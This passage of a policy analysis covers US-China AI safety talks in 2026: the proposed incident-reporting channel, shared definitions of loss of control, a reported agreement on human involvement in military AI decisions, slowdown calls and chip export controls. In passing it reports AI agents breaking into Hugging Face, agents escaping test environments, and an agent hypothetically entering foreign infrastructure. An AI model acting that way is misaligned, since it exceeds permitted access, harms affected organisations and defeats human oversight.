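The Chinese column follows Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the foreign ministry's wording in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The American column follows the White House statement as reported by Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, by CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and by the Greek technology site InfoCom.

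The difference over the name matters less than it appears to, because President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. He thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The American title therefore doesn't show that the talks are about systems far more capable than people. Using the same name in Chinese would have given superintelligence a standing that policy documents had not given it. Xinhua's report does not use the term or mention any agreement to adopt it.

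Neither government defined an "incident" or said what it would tell the other. The social media account Yuyuan Tantian, which has links to the state broadcaster, described what China might want in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It cited a person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. It then set out three possible subjects:

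- common definitions, such as which risks count as major and which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control;
- rules for reporting incidents, including which ones to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens if a country fails to report;
- a wider setting for the talks, in which China takes a full part and more countries are heard.

The last point is an attempt to reconcile a bilateral deal with China's public support for inclusive governance. The first two points are more surprising if Graylin was right when he predicted in July that loss of control would get little support. He may have underestimated official interest. Opinion may also have changed quickly after OpenAI disclosed later that month that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. By September, China's safety framework described agents that escape their test environments.

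In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said that to set up an incident channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for sharing them. Each would probably also need technical staff. China does not yet require companies to report loss-of-control incidents, though the disclosure rules that the planning ministry promised in November could introduce that requirement.

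Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, explains why the channel could be useful. If an American agent got into Chinese infrastructure by accident, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that the intrusion was not deliberate. Graylin heard a similar argument in Shanghai, at a session on cooperation over AGI. The speakers wanted a shared vocabulary and shared reporting forms rather than shared laws. They pointed to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed while they were still enemies.

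### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit.

Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed on one substantive point, that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Under the agreement he described, neither country should launch a major military operation without a person taking part (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If it holds, this agreement is broader than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that people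 should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The evidence for the agreement is thin, however. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes it. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi used the same language in his July speech, and it doesn't mention the military. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese readout also promised greater cooperation on AI. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those were, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping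 între patru ochi*.

That month, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi and his Dutch counterpart issued a joint statement supporting a UN role in governing military AI, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad, which cites the South China Morning Post. Huang Jing, a professor at Shanghai International Studies University, called the statement a very positive sign and said talks were needed to stop military AI from getting out of control worldwide.

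The officials were to hold their own dialogue after the summit. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date. By 2 December neither government seemed to have published an account of a meeting, so it may have taken place quietly or been postponed. The incident channel also had no published rules.

Most of this discussion left out what developers must do before they release a system. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin on 24 November that this was the next thing worth discussing. A hotline helps after something has gone wrong. Bessent's talk of exchanging testing methods is closer to Abiri's suggestion, but an exchange would not oblige any company to use the methods.

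### Replies to calls for a slowdown

Some Americans want fewer new models and a firm limit on how capable they become, which these talks do not offer. In November the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reported. Warnings from American researchers had prompted the Chinese foreign ministry to call for stronger safeguards in September, but the ministry did not offer to slow AI development.

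Chinese advisers have said little in public in direct response to such calls. Li Meng and Zeng Yi have questioned the race towards more powerful AI, so a Chinese adviser could probably support a joint slowdown without straying from acceptable opinion. But the recurring arguments in Chinese articles and interviews are about access to technology, and most of them predate the American calls.

Xue and Chen write that certain countries use AI governance to protect their technological lead. They also praise China for avoiding regulation heavy enough to suppress innovation, a position that leaves little room for a pause. Dong Ting similarly suspects that safety talk serves American companies. On 13 November, Wang Yi told American visitors that he wanted more dialogue on AI and opposed treating too many subjects as security matters, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác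 AI* (2026).

This suspicion has a reasonable basis, because American laboratories would stay ahead if both countries slowed down equally. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes a freeze even less attractive to Beijing. A Chinese negotiator would probably ask for something in return, most obviously better access to chips.

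Graylin and colleagues report that export controls are now the main Chinese grievance, ahead of tariffs. The most common request from the people Graylin met was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its restriction lists. Several also argued that the controls make AI less safe, because a laboratory short of computing power will test less thoroughly. They said that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power.

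The claim about testing is plausible, but it comes from people who want the chips, so it needs better evidence than their word. Graylin found that laboratories treat safety mainly as compliance, which suggests that they might use extra computing power to train larger models. Offering outside evaluators computing power that they could use only for safety tests would answer the complaint without that risk. American supporters of the controls also see slowing Chinese development as the purpose of the controls. Bessent says that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

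The controls seem to weaken trust. People in Shanghai told Graylin that they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its word. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its rules again, including those on chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Graylin had found that China's leading laboratories still trained their best models largely on chips rented this way. Beijing called the move "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

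Yet the controls have not stopped the talks. Xi still met Trump, and both governments promised to cooperate on AI. The controls are more likely to limit what each side is willing to reveal. A government that reports an escaped agent also gives its rival some information about what its laboratories can build and how well they guard it. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives will depend on how both countries protect such information.

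Chinese advisers can also fairly ask who in the United States is offering to slow down. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence and said Washington would not allow rules that destroyed the technology's potential. He called it almost completely good, but said people had to watch it.
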